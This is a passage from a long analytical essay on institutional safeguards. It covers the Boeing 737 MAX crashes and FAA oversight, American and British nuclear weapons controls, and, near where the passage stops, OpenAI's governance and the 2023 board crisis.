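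One of these employees approved the plan to describe MCAS as part of Speed Trim. In 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. After a test flight in 2016, another raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation, but colleagues discounted them. The committee found no sign that either warning reached the FAA. At least four delegated employees knew about the ten-second test. Withholding such information from the FAA did not always break the rules. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it.

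The FAA also made mistakes in the work it did not delegate. An international panel of regulators found that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other. The panel thought engineers with all the information would probably have demanded a formal review. They might then have noticed that the stabilizer could overpower the controls pilots use to raise the nose.

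Returning all the work to government staff would not have guaranteed independence either. Boeing removed a lightning-protection foil from about 40 sets of wings for another aircraft, the 787, before getting FAA approval. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change in February 2019, but FAA managers reversed the decision a week later when Boeing appealed. One FAA official suspected that Boeing had built the wings first to make refusal expensive.

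Delegation is defensible because engineers usually understand their own designs best, and the FAA has delegated work for decades while flying became safer. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the system generally sound. The MAX case is stronger evidence against letting a company control the careers of its own inspectors than against using its engineers.

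### One faulty sensor, twice

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a second-hand angle sensor to a 737 MAX owned by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and the plane landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabilizer's movements or the use of the switches.

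The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. The false reading set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, and then MCAS lowered the nose. The captain raised it with a switch on his control column. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS could activate again, because the sensor still indicated a high angle. This happened more than 20 times. Thirteen minutes after take-off, the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

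Boeing had treated the pilots as the backup if MCAS went wrong. But the bad sensor that caused MCAS to malfunction also set off misleading alarms, which made it harder for the pilots to diagnose the fault. This was a common-cause failure, in which a single fault impairs both a system and its backup.

A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped. Boeing had intended every MAX to have one, but in August 2017 it discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, fewer than 20 percent of the fleet. Boeing planned to fix the alert in 2020 and did not tell airlines or the FAA about the problem until after the Lion Air crash, while Lion Air's manual described the alert as if it worked.

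In early November, Boeing and the FAA issued bulletins telling pilots how to respond to a runaway stabilizer, but neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines only after they asked. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding them. As at NASA, those who doubted the aircraft had to prove it was dangerous, even though 189 people had already died.

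On 10 March 2019 the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The crew used the cutout switches, as Boeing had advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand. They restored electrical power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

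The crashes had other causes besides Boeing's design. According to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance. American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia's 2022 final report paid too little attention to how the crew had flown, including their failure to reduce engine power. Better pilots or mechanics might have prevented either crash, but an airliner's designer has to expect some confused crews and bad repairs. The first Lion Air crew survived partly because they happened to have a third pilot.

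### New software and a new law

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer farther than pilots can counter by pulling back on the column. The disagreement alert works on every aircraft. Pilots must also train in a simulator before flying the MAX, a requirement Boeing had tried to avoid.

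Comparing the two sensors protects against one failing, but both can fail together. In 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan in France, killing seven people, after ice had stuck two of its three angle sensors in similar positions and the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The limits on MCAS's movement are therefore still valuable, because they protect the aircraft if both sensors are wrong.

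Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who does certification work on its behalf, and must assign its own advisers to talk to these employees. Companies face penalties for interfering with the employees' work. The law also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff.

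The law left Boeing in charge of these employees' pay. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the law reported that Boeing had made retaliation against them harder but that it was still possible, particularly through salaries and layoff decisions. Congress had also loosened its own rules. The 2020 law set a two-year deadline for new aircraft to have a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacked. When two new versions of the MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements, including another source of angle-of-attack data.

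### The missing bolts and the criminal case

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair without recording that they had opened it, so nobody knew to inspect the bolts. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and said that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed. The blowout did not involve MCAS, so repairing that software could not have prevented it.

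In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and it later capped production of the MAX at 38 a month. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) notes that in September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated authority to approve a MAX that the colleague believed did not meet the standards. Later that month, the FAA still let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. This let the FAA regularly compare its findings with Boeing's. In October it raised the production cap to 42.

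The blowout also revived the criminal case over the crashes. In January 2021 the Justice Department had charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions for three years. The panel blew out two days before that period ended, as the lawyer for the victims' families points out in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department, under a new administration, offered Boeing a deal that required no guilty plea.

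Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, put $444.5 million into a fund for the families and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. That November, O'Connor dismissed the charge because he believed he had no power to refuse, but he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors had feared an acquittal at trial, and that Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 families supported the deal. In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). A jury had acquitted Forkner, the only individual charged, in 2022.

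Civil cases continued. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) describes a widow hearing Boeing accept full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court that August. An Illinois jury awarded $29 million that month to the family of a UN engineer killed in the crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. But Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that a Delaware court dismissed a suit that sought to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the failures behind the blowout.

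The 2025 fine was smaller than the discount Boeing might have owed Southwest. But Boeing lost more than $20 billion in total from the grounding, so a lack of financial consequences is a poor explanation for what went wrong. Even a huge potential loss does little to deter managers who do not expect a crash.

### When a technological fix works

In 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules in *Nature* for telling which problems technology can solve. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* describes their contrast between childhood vaccination, where research has brought great progress, and teaching children to read, where it has brought much less. Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* treats the rules as an answer to Weinberg's challenge to identify where technology can bypass a social problem.

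1. The technology must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine produces immunity in much the same way whoever gives the injection, whereas a reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the school.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by clear and uncontroversial measures. They can count cases of measles, but they disagree about what counts as good teaching.
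3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccine researchers had been building on the same basic method since the eighteenth century.

MCAS did badly on the first rule. It could lower the nose by itself, but when its sensor failed, safety depended on pilots who had not been told about it. On the second rule, MCAS passed a clear test of whether the controls felt smooth, but that test measured only how the software behaved with correct data. How pilots would respond to false data was more important, and that was only assumed. The result on the third rule is less clear. Electric stabilizer controls were well established, so it was plausible to call MCAS an addition to Speed Trim, but Boeing was using the stabilizer in a new way.

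The revised MCAS does much better, because it switches itself off when the sensors disagree and requires less of the pilots. The rules therefore do not show that Boeing should never have used software, but they suggest considering what people must do when a device fails, as well as what the device does when it works.

### Automation and the safety of flying

Flying has become far safer as computers have taken over more of it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Automatic warnings have made it much rarer for pilots to fly a working aircraft into a mountain, once a leading cause of death in airliners. Removing automation because of MCAS would probably kill more people than it saved.

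These figures reflect improvements in engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training as well as automation. Aviation also has unusually good ways of learning from failure. Under an international agreement, the country where an accident happens investigates it to prevent future ones, and other countries can take part. ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records Australia's role in the Lion Air inquiry. The NTSB is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator, as it did over the missing bolts.

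Confidential reporting catches some mistakes before anyone dies. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misread an approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing 92 people. The FAA started a reporting scheme, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. This fits the research on crowding out, because the FAA gives up some punishment to get information it could not obtain by force.

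But people can report a fault properly only if they know what to look for. The captain who landed safely in Jakarta described the warnings he had seen, but nobody had told him about the system behind them. After the Lion Air crash, an American captain complained through NASA's reporting scheme that the MAX's manual was "almost criminally insufficient". NASA could pass on the warning but had no power to ground the aircraft, and the FAA, which did, waited until after the second crash.

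## Nuclear weapons: locks, the two-person rule and the president's sole authority

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing rewrote its software, but American commanders wanted some nuclear weapons ready to fire at every moment of the Cold War. Engineers had to make the weapons safe in that condition. They tried harder than anyone in the earlier cases to avoid depending on a single person. Missile officers must act in pairs, many bombs have coded locks, and parts inside the warhead are supposed to prevent a nuclear explosion even in a plane crash. These safeguards restrain everyone below the president, who can order a launch alone.

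### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the central difficulty in controlling nuclear weapons the always/never dilemma. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and must never work otherwise. These aims conflict because a lock that stops a rogue officer will also stop a loyal one whose code has not arrived. A 1959 study at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers many of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, concluded that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the weapons had to be ready. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reproduces the declassified study.

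The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. Two qualified people must be present, each able to tell if the other does something wrong. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the rule works for land-based missiles. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. A crew casts one vote to launch when both officers turn their keys at the same moment, and two votes launch the missiles. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people.

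The voting system is a compromise between ensuring that missiles always launch when ordered and ensuring that they never launch otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each crew has a one in ten chance of failing to carry out a genuine order and a one in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without one. If all five crews had to vote to launch, a genuine order would fail about 41 percent of the time. If one vote were enough, the chance of an unauthorised launch would be about one in 200. Requiring two votes reduces the chance that a genuine order fails to about one in 2,200 and the chance of an unauthorised launch to about one in 100,000. These figures assume that the crews act independently, so they do not cover common-cause failures, such as a forged order that deceives every crew. The system also limits what conscientious officers can prevent, since the missiles could still launch if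 six of the ten officers refused.

### Locks for the weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. American soldiers had custody of the weapons, but allied crews would deliver some of them in a war. Members of the congressional atomic energy committee toured the bases that year with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. Agnew saw American bombs loaded on aircraft with German markings, guarded by one young American with a rifle. He asked Sandia whether it could put a lock on the bombs.

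The result was the permissive action link, a switch built into the weapon that blocks the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. Officials hoped the locks could stop a single deranged person, American or allied troops acting without authorisation in a tense crisis, and even an organised group that seized a weapon by force. They also wanted the locks to satisfy the legal requirement that the United States keep control of the weapons.

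President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to install the locks, according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy doubted whether the existing arrangements were legal. In June 1962, he committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*).

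The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and considered the weapons in Europe safe enough. They reasonably worried that a Soviet attack might destroy the communications that carried the codes, or overrun a base before the codes arrived, leaving its defenders with useless weapons. In the earlier formula, *c* included the chance of losing a battle or a war. Engineers changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link because it sounded less restrictive.

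Kennedy's order covered only weapons in NATO commands, and other forces went without locks for much longer. Knight-Boyle notes that submarine crews could technically launch without a code from outside until 1997. For decades, then, the protection against a rogue submarine crew was the number of people who would have had to cooperate in a launch.

### Did a row of zeros unlock the missiles?

Bruce Blair served as an Air Force launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and later studied nuclear command. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he claimed that the Air Force had made the locks on its Minuteman missiles useless by setting the unlock code to eight zeros. He told this to Robert McNamara, who had been defense secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, and reported that McNamara was outraged.

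In a document prepared for Congress, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. A technical manual updated in 1973 stated that the code switches in the underground launch centres would normally be set to 00000000. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch that unlocked the missiles, but none for entering a different code. The 1978 checklist required crews to enter a code that arrived with the launch order.

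An official Air Force history for 1977 supports Blair on the main point. According to that history, the Air Force had to remove the enabling code from launch centres to stop them from being able to launch independently. The people the code was supposed to restrain had therefore had access to it. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), the security researcher Steven Bellovin objected that Blair had confused permissive action links with other controls on use. The distinction matters for the engineering, because a lock on a missile's launch equipment is not a lock inside its warhead, but it does not make the Air Force's denial more credible.

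Blair attributes the 1977 change to the Air Force's wish to save money by having fewer crews. The remaining crews would be on alert duty more often, so the Air Force decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. Officers had already been doing this in violation of the two-person rule, Blair writes, and their superiors had ignored it. Once the Air Force relaxed the rule, it needed another safeguard to replace the second officer's oversight. The lock was a good one, because an officer who was awake alone could not supply the missing code.

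Nobody is known to have attempted an unauthorised launch in the years before the change. The rule that two crews had to vote may explain this, but the crews' good conduct must be part of the reason, so the episode is partial evidence against the case for structural safeguards.

### The Goldsboro bombs

Locks and paired officers protect weapons from people, but crashes and fires require a different kind of protection. Early bombs were fairly simple to make safe because crews stored the nuclear material separately and inserted it only when preparing the bomb for use. In the late 1950s the United States introduced weapons with the material sealed inside, which were ready sooner but depended on switches and circuits for safety. The Joint Chiefs called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion negligible and cited four separate control mechanisms.

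In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, while on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air in case of a surprise attack. Three of the eight crew died, and two hydrogen bombs fell. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

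As the aircraft tore apart, it pulled out pins that a crew member would normally have removed, and both bombs began the sequence that leads to an explosion. The first came down by parachute and landed almost intact. It did not explode because its arming switch was still set to "safe". The second fell without a parachute and hit the ground so hard that the impact turned its switch to "armed" and broke the contacts inside. That bomb was probably not close to exploding, because without the parachute its main battery never started, but it showed that a crash could move the same part that had kept the first from exploding.

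Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969. In a memo that the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained in 2013, Jones concluded that a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe (Connecticut Public, 2013). Jones counted three failures among the bomb's four safety devices (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). He judged the bomb not safe enough for airborne alert.

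The Joint Chiefs' confidence depended on the four safety devices failing separately, but one crash had defeated three of them. A defender of the design could answer that the switch held, and that there were four devices so that one could hold if the others failed. Switches of that type had failed in other incidents, though.

The Air Force kept flying armed bombers for another seven years. In 1966 one collided with a tanker near Palomares, Spain, and conventional explosives in its bombs scattered plutonium over the countryside. Another crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, again spreading radioactive debris. The Pentagon did not end airborne alert until after this crash.

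Engineers also changed the weapons. Under a rule called one-point safety, an explosion that starts at any single point in the conventional explosive must not cause a nuclear one. Another design combines a "strong link", a switch that stays open unless it receives a distinctive signal, with a "weak link", a part that fails early in a fire. The strong link should survive until the weak link has failed, after which the bomb cannot work even if heat destroys every other barrier. Less sensitive explosives reduce the risk of another accident like Palomares. These are structural safeguards in the strictest sense because they don't depend on anyone at the scene acting correctly.

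After Thule, officials set a limit of one in a million on the annual risk of an accidental nuclear explosion across an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they could not show whether older weapons met this standard, or even calculate how unsafe a weapon was in some kinds of accident. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual replacement would be enough, since no accidental explosion had occurred. NASA's managers reasoned the same way about foam. Some of Sandia's staff found the officials' reasoning disturbing, and they identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their advice in principle in 1979, but a Sandia history written in 1986 still listed the same four as a concern.

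### One person at the top

Presidential control began as a safeguard against generals. In July 1945 the War Department issued the order to use atomic bombs on Japan, which allowed the air force to drop more bombs as soon as the bombs were ready. After Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his approval. Official policy in 1948 left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president.

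Later presidents delegated some of this power. In the 1950s the United States would have had little warning of an attack, and its communications were slow, so Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, standing orders provided for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country was responsible. Johnson revised those orders in 1968. As communications improved, his successors withdrew the remaining advance authority, and the last known delegation ended in 1992.

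The president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of military advisers or Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) explains. The president carries a card with a code and reads the code to a military command centre. This proves who is speaking but doesn't check whether the order is sensible. The centre can send a message of about 150 characters to the missile crews within a minute or so. Land-based missiles could leave two minutes later and submarine missiles in about 15, and no one can recall them after launch.

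The strongest argument for the president's sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and the president would have less than ten minutes to decide after officers had detected and checked it. A committee might not be able to meet in time. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* gives two more arguments. Deterrence depends on enemies believing that retaliation will follow, and a single civilian commander prevents officers from starting a war on their own. An elected president also has a better claim to make the decision than an appointed official with a veto.

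Speed matters less than it seems because the United States can absorb an attack and still retaliate, mainly from submarines. Its 2022 policy did not rely on launching before enemy missiles land. According to the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom, a military adviser in the Carter White House, had already recommended cancelling the option to launch during an attack, but his superiors ignored him. Speed matters least when the president wants to strike first and no missiles are on their way, because there may be hours or days to consult other people.

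### Could officers refuse?

Officers must disobey an unlawful order. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that a president who called without warning would face questions about what had happened and why nuclear weapons were under discussion. He thought it implausible that officers would simply comply. But missile crews underground would know almost nothing about the reasons for an order. They would assume it was lawful, and they could face the death penalty for disobeying a lawful order in wartime. Any refusal would therefore have to come from a few senior officers, who would need to be well informed and brave.

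Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, worries more about an erratic president in wartime, when a nuclear strike is easier to justify. An officer might accept that killing seven million foreign civilians was proportionate if he believed it would save 170 million Americans. Legal training can help him test that belief, but he still couldn't be certain it was true.

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It faced a real difficulty, since a crew that investigated the president's state of mind could not respond quickly. But Hering was asking about the president, the only person the system did not check.

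The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons became an urgent concern in 1974. As the Watergate scandal worsened, Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and behaving erratically. His defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told military officials to check with him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, if Nixon gave a nuclear order. Schlesinger had no legal power to require this, and officers were not obliged to comply. Nixon resigned that August without giving such an order, so the instruction was never tested.

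General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took a similar step at the end of Donald Trump's first term, when he asked officers to call him if the president ordered a nuclear launch. Milley was not in the chain of command, but according to the Congressional Research Service, he later described himself as part of the chain of communication. These officials may have made the country safer, but they did so by improvising a rule that was not in the law. If officers get used to deciding which presidents to obey, they weaken the civilian control that sole authority was meant to secure.

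### Proposals to limit a first strike

The best-known bill, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would forbid spending federal money on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Sirota argues in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* that this would help Congress as well as officers, who could refuse an order that came without proof of authorisation. The 2025 version had 26 co-sponsors in the House and seven in the Senate, but Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* reported that no committee had held a hearing on it.

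Another bill would make the defense secretary certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and lawful. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would also require the attorney general to certify that the order was legal, except during an enemy attack. The president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, which limits the independence of these checks. Virginia's judges were in a similar position because the legislature paid them.

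The war with Iran that began in February 2026 revived the debate over the president's sole authority. On 7 April Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that the president showed psychological traits that could lead to an indefensible nuclear attack. The former officials Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, in the Los Angeles Times article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), called for a law requiring the president to consult congressional leaders before a first strike, except in a declared war or when a nuclear attack is imminent. Consultation would slow a rash decision, but the president could still order the strike.

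Congress's record on the same war gives some reason to doubt that it would restrain a president. The War Powers Resolution limits unauthorised fighting to 60 days, but the administration argued that a ceasefire had stopped the count. In July 2026 the House voted 214 to 208 for a resolution against the war, while the Senate rejected a separate one 49 to 47, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. A rule requiring Congress to approve a strike in advance would at least leave the president without authorisation if Congress did not act.

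Knight-Boyle finds problems with every proposal. Limits on a commander-in-chief during a war may be unconstitutional, and lawyers could still be arguing over whether an attack was imminent as missiles approached. If a second person had to approve every launch, that person might be dead or disagree. She concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the danger.

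Her objections are strong for retaliation but weaker for a first strike in peacetime, when disagreement between two officials would leave the country at peace. The hard cases lie between the two, such as a conventional war that an ally is losing. Allies who rely on American protection might trust it less if Congress had to vote first, and some could then want their own nuclear weapons.

Another approach gives the president more time. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina propose taking land-based missiles off alert, so that nobody could launch them within minutes on a false warning. Weaver replies that the missiles' guidance systems often break when technicians switch them off and on again, and that in a crisis each side might race to get its missiles ready first. A president could also decide during an apparent attack to retaliate, but delay the launch until a set hour,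 by which time a false alarm would be obvious.

### Britain's submarines

Britain also leaves the decision to one person, the prime minister, but has made different choices about locks and speed. Its nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and at least one submarine has been on patrol at all times since 1969. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the submarine commanders, who would open it only if an attack had destroyed the government. In it, the prime minister might tell them to retaliate, to hold fire or to use their own judgement.

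As far as is publicly known, British submarines have no lock that needs a code from outside. The crew must cooperate to fire, but they could do so without the government. When officials considered fitting such locks in the 1960s, the Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. This resembles Frey's point that a control can insult the people it restrains. The navy also had a practical reason to object, since a lock could stop a submarine from retaliating after London had been destroyed.

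More than half a century has passed without an unauthorised British launch, which supports the navy's trust in its officers. But Britain has had few submarines at sea, so it has needed to trust far fewer crews than the United States. Its experience is a stronger challenge to the American argument about speed. Since the 1990s the submarine on patrol has normally been at several days' notice to fire, because Britain expects it to survive an attack. Britain can do this partly because of its alliance with the United States. Still, its policy suggests that a country whose weapons can survive an attack can deter an enemy without being ready to reply instantly.

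### Can good organisations prevent accidents?

Scholars disagree about whether any organisation can run such a system safely for long. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, where serious accidents were rarer than the danger of the work would suggest. Their account, known as high-reliability theory, described leaders who put safety first, constant training, backups for people and equipment, and junior staff who could act on what they saw. On a carrier, even a low-ranking sailor could stop a landing if the deck was not clear.

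Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the Berkeley researchers' view against Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in unexpected ways and there is little time to recover. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined American nuclear forces. These seemed to favour the Berkeley view because they had ample money and strict discipline and had never started a war by accident. He found many more close calls than the public record had suggested.

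During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake caused the alarm to sound the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. The alarms were linked to make the bases safer, but without the link the false alarm would have affected only Duluth.

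The bomber that crashed at Thule was a backup too. It was circling an early-warning radar station so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station if headquarters lost contact with it. If the burning aircraft had hit the station, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it might at the start of a Soviet attack.

Sagan later described how people can also undo the benefit of a backup. Suppose one careful inspector finds 90 percent of faults. Two equally careful inspectors working independently would miss only 1 percent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and finds only 65 percent, together they miss about 12 percent, which is worse than one careful inspector alone. Something similar happened in 2007, when an Air Force crew mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana. Several people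 should have checked the warheads and did not, and nobody noticed the missiles were missing for about 36 hours. Extra protection can also encourage an organisation to take more risks.

La Porte replied that Sagan had made the Berkeley group sound more optimistic than it was. The group had described how some organisations achieve unusually good records, but had never claimed that they could avoid accidents for ever. This narrows the dispute, because both sides accept that backups help when they are independent and staff stay alert. Sagan's evidence is mainly about how often armed forces fail to meet those conditions. Sagan also thought that secrecy and fear of blame stopped armed forces from learning. Nuclear forces have never fought the war they train for, whereas the Berkeley researchers had mostly studied organisations that did their real work every day.

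### Eighty years without an accidental explosion

The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion since 1945 is evidence of safety, but far too little to show that weapons meet the official standard. If the chance of one had been 1 percent a year, the world would have had about a 45 percent chance of getting through 80 years without one. At 5 percent a year, that chance would have been less than 2 percent, so the record does count against a risk that high. Confirming a risk of one in a million a year from experience alone would take millions of years. Engineers therefore have to rely on tests of each part and on assumptions about how parts fail together, and the Goldsboro accident showed that those assumptions could be badly wrong.

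Near misses offer more information but are hard to interpret. People disagree about whether Goldsboro was luck, because only one switch was left, or a success, because that switch held. They disagree in the same way about the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Relations were tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner that month. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles and he did not trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

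Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His superiors could have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack, and some historians doubt that a different report would have led to war. The Soviet system put a person between the satellite and the leadership, which was a structural safeguard of a sort, but it worked because of what that person believed. Petrov thought he had been more willing to question the computer than colleagues with a purely military education, and another officer might have passed on the warning as real. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm. Dumbacher notes that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement leaves room for someone like Petrov but does not ensure that such a person will be on duty.

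## AI companies: charters, boards and safety pledges

OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable AI systems, set out to restrain themselves, whereas the officials who put locks on nuclear weapons were mostly restraining other people. The companies' founders warned that AI could be catastrophic, and expected investors and competitors to pressure them as it improved. Both companies therefore published safety promises and gave some power over the business to people who owned no part of it.

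### OpenAI's first board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders thought a public charity was the best way to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In its 2018 charter, it promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing and help that project. Nobody outside OpenAI could decide whether a rival had come close enough, or make the company act, so the promise depended on OpenAI choosing to keep it.

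Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return, and Microsoft later invested billions of dollars in it. The non-profit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive. Its directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors, and most held no stake in the subsidiary.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale at risk. He returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him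 left the board.

The directors controlled the company and, in Hurwicz's terms, made a legal move, but they lost the true game because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that the board was supposed to check the chief executive and "dissolved on contact with him". He thinks the episode discredits the whole idea of trusting a company's structure.

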